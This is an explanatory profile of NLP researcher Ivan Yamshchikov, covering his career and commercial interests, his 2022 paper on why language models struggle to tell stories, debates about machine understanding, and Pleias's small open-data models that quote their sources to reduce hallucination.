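# Ivan Yamshchikov on ChatGPT and large language models in Russian-language media

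## Who Ivan Yamshchikov is and where he has commented on AI

Ivan Yamshchikov (Иван Ямщиков) is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He is a professor at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt (THWS) in Germany and a co-founder of Pleias, a Paris company that builds large language models. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write and answer questions. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs famous. By then, Yamshchikov had spent years working at Russian technology companies, including one where his job was to promote AI in public.

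### Career

Before he worked in AI, Yamshchikov was a television presenter on Petersburg's 5th Channel from 2005 to 2008, according to *Ivan Yamshchikov*, his profile page at Harbour.Space, a Barcelona university where he teaches short courses. In July 2011 he joined Yandex, the Russian search company, as an analyst. He went on to head a research group for new products and then to manage AI projects, and left in February 2017.

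In February 2018 he became "AI evangelist" at ABBYY, a company best known for software that reads text from scanned documents. An evangelist promotes a technology to journalists, conference audiences and possible customers. He held the post until November 2020, while also working as a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. His career typically mixes research and promotion, which makes him harder to classify than someone who is only an academic or a businessman.

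In January 2021 he became an associate professor at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in St Petersburg, where he founded LEYA, a language-processing laboratory. Both jobs ended in July 2022, so he no longer held a Russian academic post when ChatGPT came out four months later. He was back at the Max Planck Institute until March 2023, when he began teaching at THWS. He became a research professor there in June, as THWS announced in *New professor* (2023). Since October 2024 he has also headed the university's AI institute, CAIRO.

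THWS sorts his research into three areas. The first is style and meaning in language, such as how to rewrite a text in another style and how to measure whether two texts mean the same thing. The second is computational creativity, which covers programs that generate music, poetry and stories. The third is language processing for the humanities and for social causes. One project in this area trained BERT, an early Google language model, on ancient Greek to work out who wrote disputed texts, and another used data analysis to improve the rehabilitation of homeless people. *Prof. Ivan P. Yamshchikov*, Constructor University's page for his adjunct post, adds more recent papers on how language models divide up text, how similar benchmark tasks (standard tests for comparing models) are to one another, and how models imitate human personality traits.

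Yamshchikov's background qualifies him to explain how language models produce text and how researchers test them. He was working on text generation before it became popular in Russia. Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race* says companies there began exploring language models seriously only after ChatGPT's success. He has less authority on the inner workings of the largest commercial models, since none of his listed posts was at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. On jobs, schools or the economy, he is one of many well-informed observers.

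### What he stands to gain

Pierre-Carl Langlais, Yamshchikov and Anastasia Stasenko founded Pleias in 2024, and he is now its chief product officer. Harbour.Space also lists him as chief scientific officer until October 2025, a year after the date it gives for the product job, so he may have held both titles, or one of the dates may be wrong. The company makes small, efficient models from open data, meaning text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for reuse. AI World's *Scaling AI responsibly* (2025) contrasts this approach with that of laboratories that build ever-larger models on proprietary data, at growing cost and legal risk. Pleias released its first models in December 2024. In *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*, Willison (2024) wrote that he was looking forward to benchmark results from outside the company.

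A founder of such a company benefits when customers think that the largest models are overpriced for ordinary office work, or that copyrighted training data is a legal liability. Yamshchikov may well believe both, and may have started the company because he did. His commercial interest is still a reason to want outside evidence for what he says on these points, but it is less of a reason to doubt him on topics such as how a model splits words.

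According to Harbour.Space, Yamshchikov started working at Pleias in February 2024, so the company's sales can hardly explain a sceptical remark about giant models from early 2023. But he had other commercial interests at the time. From 2022 to the end of 2024 he was head of ecosystem strategy at Toloka, which supplies AI developers with hand-labelled data and benefits if models still need human judgement. Since November 2020 he has also been strategy director at SkillFactory, a Russian school that sells courses in programming and data science and benefits if people feel they must retrain.

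Yamshchikov's start at SkillFactory gives a small example of the problem. ICT.Moscow's *Former AI evangelist at ABBYY Ivan Yamshchikov became Chief Strategy Officer* (2020) summarises a report in the Russian business outlet RB.ru, in which he called SkillFactory the leader in data science training and said he meant to help make it the best school in Russia for programming and analytics. He was speaking as a new executive promoting his company, but an outlet could introduce him that same month as a Max Planck researcher.

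### His remarks in Russian-language media

Searches by name and subject found no Russian-language interview, column, podcast or broadcast of his from 2022 or later, but they covered few Russian websites, so some may well exist. The RB.ru report predates 2022 and is about a job, not language models. ICT Week's *Ivan Yamshchikov*, from a technology event in Uzbekistan, lists him as a speaker with his THWS and Pleias titles but gives no date or subject for any talk.

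His scientific papers can show what he worked on, and his company's publications can show what Pleias wanted to sell. But a paper with three or four co-authors is a poor guide to what one of them would tell a newspaper, and a company text is even less reliable.

The questions Russian journalists were asking academics in early 2023 are easier to establish. ChatGPT had come as a shock in Russia, whose AI strategy centred on defence, manufacturing and agriculture (The Moscow Times, 2023). The country's AI sector was already losing staff and access to Nvidia's chips after the invasion of Ukraine. Then, at the start of February, a student at the Russian State University for the Humanities described on Twitter how he had produced his bachelor's thesis with ChatGPT in 23 hours and successfully defended it.

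In *ChatGPT*, a content analysis of Russian media coverage of the affair, Sibagatulina (2023) found that professors and teachers tended to want ChatGPT either kept out of universities or used in teaching. The headlines in her references differ on ChatGPT's role. Some outlets wrote that the student had defended a thesis "with the help of" ChatGPT, while ForPost, a Sevastopol news site, wrote that the neural network had written it for him. The technology site iXBT led with the grade, a bare pass.

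The study covers one education scandal over a few weeks, so it doesn't show what the press asked in 2024 or later. It does give an idea of the setting in which a language-processing specialist would have been speaking that winter. Journalists wanted to know whether using ChatGPT should be allowed, and they cared about how it works and how far its text could be trusted mainly because that would help answer the question.

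### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tikhomirov (2025) illustrates this in a Moscow State University lecture, *Большие языковые модели (LLM/БЯМ)* ("Large language models"), with the example "The first man in space was ___?" A model trained on enough text will give "Gagarin" most of the probability, because such sentences usually continue that way. To write, the program picks one token, generally a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

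The same numbers allow a comparison of whole sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those before it:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Tikhomirov's other example compares "I ate a fried nail" with "I ate a fried steak". Only the last word differs, so all the earlier factors are equal and the sentences' relative probability depends only on that word. If a model gave "steak" a probability of 0.02 at that point and "nail" 0.00001 (invented figures), it would rate the steak sentence as 2,000 times more probable.

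Training sets these probabilities. The program predicts the next token in a real text, compares its prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to give the right token a higher score. It does this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers of a chatbot then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it replies to a question instead of just continuing the text.

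Yamshchikov has studied different ways of dividing text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, so common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024), which he wrote with Chizhov, Arnett and Korotkova, is about refining the vocabulary during the merging.

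The program never checks a fact in the basic loop. It answers "Gagarin" because that is the answer in its training texts. In *Основы практического применения больших языковых моделей (LLM) в научно-технической деятельности*, a talk on using language models in scientific and technical work, Kudryavtsev (2025) concluded that such a model is "not a mind, but a very complex autocomplete". "Autocomplete" fairly describes the procedure, but the procedure alone cannot settle whether the model is a mind, since predicting the next line of a worked physics problem may require a good deal of physics.

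### The models and their dates

Any remark about what language models can do depends on which model the speaker had in mind. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much stronger than the model behind the first ChatGPT. In September 2024 it previewed o1, the first of its "reasoning models". These still predict one token at a time, but further training has led them to write out long intermediate working before they answer, which sharply improved their results in mathematics and programming. The models of 2025 and 2026 took this further and increasingly worked as agents, using other software to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

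The table sets these dates beside the main posts that Harbour.Space lists for Yamshchikov.

| Date | Models | His posts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Max Planck Institute, Toloka, SkillFactory |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Moving from the Max Planck Institute to THWS; Toloka, SkillFactory |
| Late 2024 | First reasoning models | THWS, Pleias, SkillFactory; Toloka until December |
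| 2025 and 2026 | Stronger reasoning models and agents | THWS, Pleias, SkillFactory |

The name "ChatGPT" can mislead in this respect because it refers to a product, and OpenAI has replaced the model inside it many times. A claim from January 2023 that ChatGPT could not do a certain sum and a claim from 2025 that it could may both have been correct.

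## What language models can do and whether they understand

In the absence of interviews, the best dated evidence of what Yamshchikov thought language models lacked is a specialist paper he wrote with Alexey Tikhonov, who worked at Inworld AI in Berlin. *What is Wrong with Language Models that Can Not Tell a Story?* dates from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. It argued that the failure to generate long, interesting stories was holding back language processing and perhaps AI as a whole. Either man might have put the argument differently on his own.

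It is a position paper, so the two ran no experiment and relied on other people's research. The models they cite include OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Google's PaLM (2022), but not ChatGPT. The paper came out at a workshop in Toronto in July 2023, according to the reference list of *Agents' Room* (2024), a paper on story generation. GPT-4 had been released four months earlier.

### Why stories

Yamshchikov and Tikhonov start with Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation. They complain that researchers have reduced his test to everyday chat, although Turing also expected the machine to handle creative tasks. The chatbots of 2022 could imitate some kinds of dialogue but struggled to invent an exciting story or a joke.

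Turing gives them less support than they suggest, because a good excuse passes for human as well as a good sonnet does. In his sample dialogue, the questioner asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the respondent declines, claiming to be bad at poetry.

In their diagnosis, Yamshchikov and Tikhonov go back to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who in 1913 counted vowels and consonants in 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The next letter was a vowel about 13% of the time after a vowel and about 66% of the time after a consonant. In their view, text generation a century later rests on ideas not far from Markov's, with much more data and computing power. They call the weakness qualitative and say that it "can not be healed by quantitative means".

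In a simple Markov chain, the next item depends only on the present one:

P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) = P(tₙ | tₙ₋₁)

A language model uses everything in its context window, the text it can process at once. Formally, a model with a window of k tokens is still a Markov chain, whose "present item" is the last k tokens instead of one letter. The comparison is correct, but it leaves out how hard it is to estimate the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible windows, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Markov could fill in his table by counting, but a language model has to give sensible probabilities for passages that nobody has written. This ability is the place to look for any grasp of meaning the model may have.

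The two also describe language models as "profoundly local" in their input and training. A novel's ending may depend on something that happened 300 pages earlier, but training rewards a model for getting the next token right. They raise the objection that these models were already doing remarkably well, so thinking in words may be mostly local too, and narrative may hardly matter.

They give two reasons why it does matter. The first is that events in a story cause other events, and the models of 2022 were poor at working out causes from text, so writing stories would be a good way to test and improve that skill. The second is that people remember stories better than facts, while software handles facts far more easily, and this mismatch hinders communication between them.

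The point about causality is more convincing, but it shows only that stories are a good test of causal reasoning. It doesn't support the paper's claim that they are a bottleneck that progress has to pass through, because researchers can also test causal reasoning with a physics problem or a faulty program, where the answer is much easier to check.

### What was missing in 2022

Some existing story generators needed a lot of human help, while others worked only in one subject area or filled in a ready-made plot. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov knew such shortcomings at first hand. In 2020 they had worked with Yana Agafonova on *Paranoid Transformer*, the "diary" of a neural network, which was published as a hardcover book with no human editing of the text. One line reads "Copyrighted protein fiction may be deemed speculative propaganda." A paranoid machine's diary needs no plot, and its readers will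 forgive some nonsense. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov concede that such projects succeed only under constraints that avoid the problem of narrative altogether.

They trace the lack of progress to data, evaluation and concepts.

Yamshchikov and Tikhonov found that most "narrative" datasets contained little that an ordinary reader would call a story. One held 493 descriptions of event sequences from 22 everyday scenarios. Another had 1,000 stories about ten scenarios, and a third had 50,000 stories of five sentences each. For longer plots, researchers had about 14,000 film synopses and 112,936 plot summaries from English Wikipedia, but a synopsis only reports what happens in a story. Most of the material was in English, and it rarely came with notes on structure or quality. The two had helped build one exception, StoryDB, which covers 42 languages. They considered data the only one of the three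 areas that was improving.

This part has aged worst, because developers trained large models on huge numbers of books and web pages, which contain plenty of whole stories, instead of waiting for labelled story collections.

Their section on evaluation uses a review of 23 papers in which people rated computer-generated text. They sorted the qualities those papers measured into five groups.

| Quality | Papers that measured it | Could software judge it in 2022? |
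|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 13 | To some extent |
| Match with a topic, style or genre | 12 | Yes, usually with a trained classifier |
| Emotional effect | 11 | Perhaps, given enough human ratings to learn from |
| Coherence | 10 | Hardly |
| Novelty or interest | 7 | Hardly |

A rater judging coherence might check different things: whether a sentence with "so" or "hence" follows from the one before, whether the text fits what the reader knows about the world, or whether it keeps to the rules of its own invented world. The second check makes little sense for fiction, since a fantasy novel can be coherent even when its events are impossible. The third is closest to what readers care about, but raters agree on it least.

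No measure in the table was both fully automatic and suited to stories. The two conclude from this that researchers cannot even explain to other people how to evaluate a narrative. That doesn't follow, because editors and literary judges regularly explain their verdicts without a formula. The review supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody had a measure practical and consistent enough to compare hundreds of generated stories. This is a serious handicap in a field that advances by comparing scores.

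The conceptual problem is that "storytelling" covers several different activities. A 2019 review by Gervás and colleagues, which the paper discusses, treated stories variously as structures, simulations, changing networks of affinity between characters, accounts of observed facts, and entertainment that works by suspense. Each approach had produced some results, but nobody could say whether one would be enough or how to combine them. Researchers also had no agreed way to write down a plot so that different people would label it alike, and methods that traced causes over a few sentences did not extend to a short story, let alone a novel.

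### How the claims have held up

GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. In 2024 Google offered a model with a window of a million tokens, enough for a long novel. Such a model is no longer local in the sense of processing only a few pages at a time, though it can still lose track of a book's plot when the whole text is in its window.

Much research on longer stories has focused on planning. Re3, a system from December 2022, repeatedly prompts a model and revises the draft, while DOC uses a detailed outline to keep a long story coherent. *Agents' Room* divides the writing into several collaborative steps. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov had treated a predefined plot structure as a sign of weakness. That objection is somewhat weaker when the program drafts the outline itself, and human novelists use outlines too.

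By October 2026 a neural network had produced a second volume of *Dead Souls*, the novel whose continuation Gogol burned shortly before his death. Yelena Yampolskaya, a former head of the Russian parliament's culture committee, called it a "naive attempt" in Gogol's style, according to Москва 24's *Ямпольская заявила, что ИИ не угрожает талантливым авторам* (2026) ("Yampolskaya says AI does not threaten talented authors"). One politician's opinion is weak evidence about quality, and the book is hard to judge without knowing how much people planned or edited it. Still, in 2022 the difficulty was getting a model to produce a long story at all, whereas Yampolskaya's complaint was about how one compared with Gogol's writing.

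The bottleneck claim has not held up well. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) presents a set of very hard questions from many academic fields and reports that the best model scored 8% on the full set. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the newer model could use tools, which may account for part of the gain. The exam is relevant because it doesn't test storytelling, and models improved this much on it without the field first settling what a good story is or how to score one.

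Reasoning models work through problems over many pages, and each step has to follow from earlier ones. A defender of the 2022 paper could fairly argue that this is rather like narrative and close to the causal skill that Yamshchikov and Tikhonov wanted. But developers achieved it largely by training models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, rather than on fiction.

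Their remark that quantity could not fix the weakness also looks too pessimistic. Since 2022, developers have not only made language models larger but also added new kinds of training. But the two were asking for mathematical models that would change how researchers understand language, and language models have improved without one.

Developers now often have one language model grade another's answers instead of using human graders, because the process is automatic and works on any kind of text. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of models that work in Russian, compared the grades that human experts and language models gave the same systems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, tended to give higher marks to itself and to related models such as o1. Such a bias is easier to catch in arithmetic than in fiction, where a model may give high marks for style to habits it shares with the writer. Human graders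 are still needed because only human readers can show when this has happened.

### Two senses of "understanding"

Saying that a model understands a text can mean that it performs well at tasks such as summarising the text, answering questions about it and drawing the right conclusions. It can also mean that the model has an inner grasp of what the words are about. Test results are direct evidence of performance, and the main dispute is whether they are also evidence of an inner grasp.

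Yamshchikov and Tikhonov judged the models of 2022 by what the models could and could not produce, so their argument supports only a claim about performance. When they write "understanding", they nearly always mean people's understanding, usually that of researchers who lack a clear idea of what a narrative is. They put "remember" in quotation marks when they apply it to software. Their argument doesn't rule out a later program that writes excellent stories, and they don't say whether such a program would understand those stories.

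Keyon Vafa, an AI researcher, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there was "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand. In the same article, the philosopher Cheryl Chen said that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. When a person says "It's raining", for example, listeners assume that the speaker knows about weather and has felt rain.

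If she is right, no exam score could show inner grasp, because a system that has never been rained on could still score high. A rise from 8% to 74.2% would be impressive but irrelevant to that question. This is the best reason not to infer inner grasp from performance, and it still applies as models improve.

One difficulty with this view is that people understand a great deal they have never experienced, such as the French Revolution or the inside of a star. Chen can reply that they build on experiences of other things, while a language model has none to build on. Some researchers reject the starting point and hold that a word gets its meaning largely from its relations to other words. "Rain", for example, gets its meaning partly from its links with "wet", "cloud" and "umbrella". A program could learn many such relations from text alone, so on this view a language model may have part of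 what understanding requires, and the question is how much.

Looking inside the models might help, but it isn't easy. Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?* (2025), an interview with the researcher Ellie Pavlick, introduces them as black boxes that cannot explain their word choices. Reasoning models now print pages of working, but this may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

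The opposite complaint is that sceptics set a new limit whenever models pass the old one. In late 2022, Alona Fyshe was preparing a TED talk on how researchers evaluate language models. She recounts in *How ChatGPT Ruined Christmas* (2024), a podcast from the Canadian AI institute Amii, that ChatGPT then made most earlier benchmarks seem out of date, and she had to start again with only weeks to go. When models pass a limit that quickly and critics name a new one just beyond it, it is reasonable to suspect that the old limit never had much to do with understanding.

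The 2022 paper is open to this charge. It asked for "novel entertaining narrative" but set no length or standard for success. It could hardly have done so, having just argued that nobody knew how to measure such a thing. In its defence, a precise measure was unnecessary then, because anyone could see a generated story lose coherence. Now that models write competent prose, a sceptic has to say in advance what a story must do to pass.

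The choice of which sense of "understanding" to use also has practical consequences. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in a review article, *Machine understanding*, that people cite advances or limits in what machines understand when they argue about machines' intelligence or safety. For much everyday work, what matters is how well the program does that work, and a buyer can test this without settling whether anything inside the program grasps the words. Inner grasp is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether good results will carry over to unfamiliar cases, but it is an indirect guide, and testing the program on those cases is a better one.

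## Invented answers, hype and practical uses

No Russian-language interviews were available, so there are no forecasts by Yamshchikov about the AI boom or practical uses to check. The nearest evidence is a technical paper, *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025), which presents two small Pleias models that quote documents in their answers. Yamshchikov is the last of its nine authors, and the paper also promotes Pleias's products.

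### Why models invent answers

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *LLM hallucinations* points out that the program is still working as its developers intended when this happens, since it has produced a probable continuation.

Suppose someone asks a model for the opening hours of the Pinewood County Tax Office, an example from the Pleias paper. The training texts contain thousands of notices about office hours, but perhaps none about this office. To use invented figures, the model might continue "The office opens at" with "9:00" at a probability of 0.4, "8:00" at 0.35 and "8:30" at 0.1. It will probably answer with one of the first two. Even if the time is wrong, the sentence will read smoothly, because the model learned the wording from all those notices but could only have learned the actual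 hours from a notice about this office.

The probabilities do show that the answer may be wrong, since they are spread over several times of day, whereas "Gagarin" gets most of the probability in the sentence about the first man in space. But the reader usually sees only the finished text. Developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure, but it will then also withhold some answers that would have been right.

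Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If an answer contains five details, each with a 90% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% per detail, it is about 95%. Better models can therefore make far fewer errors and still occasionally produce a false answer that looks like the correct ones.

Langlais and colleagues also cite research showing that models recall facts better when they have more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They write that models with 125 to 500 million parameters carry a higher risk of hallucination, and the smaller of their own two models has 350 million. A company that sells models this small has a strong reason not to rely on them to store facts. It kept the facts in documents outside the model instead.

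### The same question with documents

This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A search program fetches documents that may help with the question, and the model then writes its answer from them.

In the Pinewood example, the search returns three short passages giving the office's address, the ways of paying property tax, and the opening hours. A model relying only on its training might answer that the office is open from nine to five. Given the passages, the Pleias model answered that the office is open from 8:30 to 4:30 on weekdays and closed on federal holidays. It quoted the sentence from the third passage, so a reader can check the answer in seconds.

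The model follows a fixed series of steps before answering. It first identifies what the user wants and labels the question answerable, trivial, in need of rewording, or unclear. If the question is trivial, the model gives a short answer immediately. Otherwise it selects the most promising sources and rates what they offer on a scale from "extensive" to "infeasible", refusing to answer if the rating is "infeasible". It then writes a draft and the final answer. The intermediate steps are in English, even if the question and answer are in French.

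Anthropic introduced a citation feature for its models in January 2025. Langlais and colleagues believe that the model identifies a passage and other software copies it into the answer. The Pleias models generate quotations token by token, so they can shorten each quotation to the relevant words. But they can also hallucinate quotations, and the Pleias team had to remove invented ones from its training examples.

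A program can easily catch an altered quotation by searching for it in the source. A shortened quotation is harder to catch because the remaining words still match. For example, if a notice of opening hours ended with "except in August" and the quotation left those words out, it would pass the check, but someone who relied on it in August would find the place closed.

### Errors that quotations expose and errors that remain

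The table applies the method to variations on the Pinewood question.

| Error | Example | Does the quotation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Nine to five", with no passage behind it | Yes, the quotation is missing or concerns something else |
| Invented quotation | Words that appear in none of the passages | Yes, a simple text search finds the error |
| Misread passage | The telephone line's hours, given as the office's | Only if the reader compares answer and quotation |
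| Outdated source | A notice from two years ago | No, unless the date is visible |
| Weaker source | A local blog, when the office's own notice was available | Only if the reader sees the other sources |
| Missing document | The search did not fetch the notice | No, and the best outcome is a refusal |

*CiteEval* (2025), a method for grading citations, treats an irrelevant citation as misleading and a relevant one as substandard if a more helpful source was available. A careful reader will notice an irrelevant citation but may miss a substandard one, because the better source isn't on the page.

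*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes similar limits in GopherCite, an earlier system that supported each answer with a single quotation from a web page found through Google. Some of those pages were unreliable. A list of approved sources would not have solved this, since even Wikipedia has errors and biases and no list covers every question. Some true statements also follow from the documents without appearing in any short passage. For example, showing which of two people is older requires two birth dates and a comparison.

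A model can also answer the wrong question with accurate quotations. The Pleias team asked its model who the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife was, and gave it passages about his life that never mentioned a wife. The model described his life in general instead of replying that the passages didn't contain the answer. Langlais and colleagues report that the released models still tend to do this.

The training method may explain part of the problem. To teach the model to refuse, the team replaced the question in about 5% of its examples with a random one unrelated to the sources. This can teach a model to decline when the documents are about something else, but the Carlsen passages were about the right man and lacked only the requested fact. That situation is probably the more common one in a law firm's archive, where dozens of documents concern the same client.

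### How Pleias tested the models

The main evaluation used three public benchmarks built on Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. To answer the questions, the model must combine at least two sources and ignore others that are often completely unrelated.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources per question | Result for the Pleias models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,557 | 10 | Best of the models tested |
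| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 10 | Comparable to the best models with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| MuSiQue | 4,185 | 20 | Good for their size, but the hardest of the three |

These are impressive results for models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. MuSiQue's questions are convoluted, but the models may also have done worse on it because their training examples never contained more than ten sources.

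Langlais and colleagues also looked at 864 questions that two larger models, from the Qwen and Llama families, both got wrong. The 350-million-parameter model solved 407 of them at least partly. They conclude that it could be a useful addition to larger models as well as a cheap substitute. The count supports using it as an addition but is weak evidence for substitution, because it leaves out every question that a larger model solved and the small one missed.

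Google's Gemma 3 12B graded the answers by comparing them with the correct ones. Pleias had used versions of the same model to write the training questions and worked answers, so the grader might favour a familiar style. Such a bias would have less effect on grades for short factual answers than for essays, and Pleias published all the answers and grades for others to check.

A larger gap is that the benchmark scores cover only the final answer. They don't measure how often the quotation supports it, so they give no hallucination rate, even though fewer hallucinations are the design's main attraction. The questions were also easier than real work in one respect. When a search covers a company's own files, most of the results are somewhat related to the question, and the Pleias team accepts that this makes the right document much harder to pick out.

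The team also translated HotpotQA into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Its models scored almost as well in those languages as in English, while the other models lost between 10% and 35% of their English score. The test did not include Russian, so a Russian school or company would have to run its own test before relying on the result.

### Open data

Pleias built both models on its first series, Pleias 1.0, which came in sizes of 350 million, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters. The paper on the later models describes those base models as "not directly usable in production". Pleias trained them only on open data, from a collection that *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Yamshchikov is one of that paper's ten authors.

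Common Corpus contains 1,998,647,168,282 tokens. About 407 billion come from government, legal and financial documents, and others come from old books and newspapers, scientific papers under free licences, web pages and computer code. Most of the text is in the public domain. The collection of books and newspapers covers more than 13 languages well, but only a small part of it is in Russian.

The legal argument for such a collection is strong. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over the use of its articles, and a takedown demand forced the removal of Books3, a set of books used to train many models. When a dataset disappears, researchers can no longer repeat work that used it. Pleias can publish Common Corpus in full, so outsiders can inspect the training data for its base models.

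This argument applies less well to the later models. They learned to quote by training on about three million exercises, with source passages from Common Corpus and questions, reasoning and answers generated by Gemma. Google's licence allows developers to train models on Gemma's output, but Google has not published Gemma's own training data, so outsiders can audit the passages more fully than the origin of the answers.

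The price of using only open data is scale. According to Langlais and colleagues, well-known models of 2025 trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, or 7 to 18 times as much. One of them, Qwen 3 0.6B, used 36 trillion tokens for 600 million parameters, which they put at 3,000 times the amount that a standard formula for dividing a training budget between size and data would recommend. This implies a recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter:

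36,000,000,000,000 ÷ 3,000 ÷ 600,000,000 = 20

A model with 3 billion parameters needs 60 billion tokens by that formula, and Common Corpus has 33 times as many, so it is large enough to train small models properly. But the formula minimizes the training compute needed to reach a given quality. Extra data can still improve a small model that will be used for years, and rivals without Pleias's restrictions can keep adding it.

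### Large budgets and small models

The strongest models have come from companies with vastly larger budgets than Pleias. Those models write programs, solve research problems in mathematics and work for hours on a task. Careful quoting doesn't give a 350-million-parameter model these abilities. Langlais and colleagues designed their models only for answering from sources, and they write that a larger general model will sometimes suit a job better.

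They reply that these models can run on modest hardware. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the 350-million-parameter model takes up about 700 megabytes and the 1.2-billion-parameter one about 2.4 gigabytes. Both fit on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8 gigabytes of memory, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The paper reports that such machines already run the models as legal assistants for people who help victims of sexual violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ukraine. For such work, keeping documents off someone else's server and operating without a reliable connection may matter more than how capable the model is.

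Privacy alone is a weaker reason to choose a very small model, because a hospital or bank can run a larger open model on its own servers, and many can afford to. The case for Pleias is strongest where the hardware is limited as well as private.

Pleias trained its small quoting models on 16 powerful Nvidia chips in Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, with exercises that Google's model had written, so its low costs depend partly on what others had already spent. A sceptic about the AI boom could reasonably use the Pleias results to argue that a narrow task doesn't need the largest model, but they don't show whether investors in the largest models will earn their money back.

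Pleias's own marketing also contains some hype. Yamshchikov's speaker biography on ictweek.uz calls the company a "Frontier AI Lab", a term that usually refers to developers of the most capable models. The same sentence gives its purpose as increasing data efficiency, which is a much better description. Yamshchikov may not have written the biography.

### Which uses are realistic

Most of the uses in the Pleias paper are forms of office search, in which software finds a rule, a figure or a passage in approved documents and shows where it came from. The paper recommends this for healthcare, finance and law, and says that citations let software "support rather than replace expert judgment". This is a modest forecast about jobs, and it suits Pleias commercially because the company sells to experts.

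Retrieval also covers only some of what people do with chatbots. Langlais and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which more than 30% of requests were for stories, role-play, poetry or other creative writing. Retrieval does little for these requests, because the user wants the program to make things up.

Publishing factual mistakes can be expensive. In 2026 a German court held Google liable for errors in the AI summaries it shows with search results. Willison quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, who support the ruling. They argue that a company would be liable if it had hired people to write the summaries, and that excusing it because a machine wrote them would reward it for replacing careful staff with an error-prone program. If other courts agree, quotations will be valuable to companies because employees can use them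 to check answers before publication, though companies will still have to pay for the checking.
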